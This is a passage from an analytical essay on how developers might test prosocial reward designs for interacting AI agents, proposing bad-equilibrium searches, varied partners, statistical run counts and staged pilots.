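Recent guidance already calls for some of the evidence a developer would need. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that tests of single agents can't predict the dynamics that emerge when agents interact. Hammond and colleagues call for evaluations with diverse partners, including hostile ones, and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes validated deployment and multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing AI agents, but acknowledges that practice for multi-agent systems is still being researched.

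For a prosocial reward, a test could combine the theorists' search for bad equilibria with the experimenters' repeated training:

1. **Search for bad equilibria** at the altruism weight under consideration. In a small game, the developer can check every joint state. In a larger one, the developer can train agents to raise the total cost, switch them to their real reward, and see where they stop.
2. **Start training from those states**, using the intended learning rule and noise level, alongside ordinary runs from random policies.
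3. **Vary the partners.** They should include selfish agents, copies of the same policy, agents that don't adapt and agents that attack, in the proportions expected at each stage of the rollout.
4. **Vary the altruism weight**, including zero, and rescale the reward each time so that a higher weight doesn't also act as a larger learning step.
5. **Count how often agents get stuck**, how long they take to leave, and what the group pays in the meantime.

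Starting in the bad state saves a great deal of training. In the combined game, fully altruistic agents with random beliefs reach the worst equilibrium in only 3.75% of cases, so an experimenter would need 79 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By starting runs there, the experimenter can immediately test whether agents escape. If none of 59 such runs gets stuck, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of getting stuck is at most 5%.

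The results can then replace the arbitrary weight on the worst case. Suppose fully altruistic agents that start on the expensive resource escape quickly in half of the runs. Their average total from that start is then 13.25 instead of 17.25, and the prosocial reward keeps its advantage in expected cost unless more than about 45% of deployments begin there, compared with 20% if no runs escape. The developer still has to estimate how often deployments will begin in the bad state, but may be able to do so by inspecting the existing system.

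Experimenters should also record how agents reach each outcome, because two groups with the same final cost may differ in how close they came to a trap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports from a joint testing exercise on AI agents that what agents do along the way is as important to assess as whether they complete the task.

Laboratory tests also have limits. The forum post *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* argues that toy games with current language models can't provide robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings. It proposes studying which properties of agents lead to which outcomes. Steps 3 and 4 do a little of this by changing one property at a time, but a simulated game may still leave out whatever matters most in the real system.

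A pilot in the real system is the natural next step. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources highlights the report's emphasis on testing in stages, from controlled simulations to monitored pilots.

A small pilot of prosocial agents can be falsely reassuring. On the series-parallel road networks with linear delays that Brown analysed, making 5% of the traffic altruistic can raise total delay by at most 5%, while making half of it altruistic can raise it by 50%. A developer who finds no harm in a pilot at 5% therefore knows little about a rollout to 50%, and would need to measure again as the share grows.
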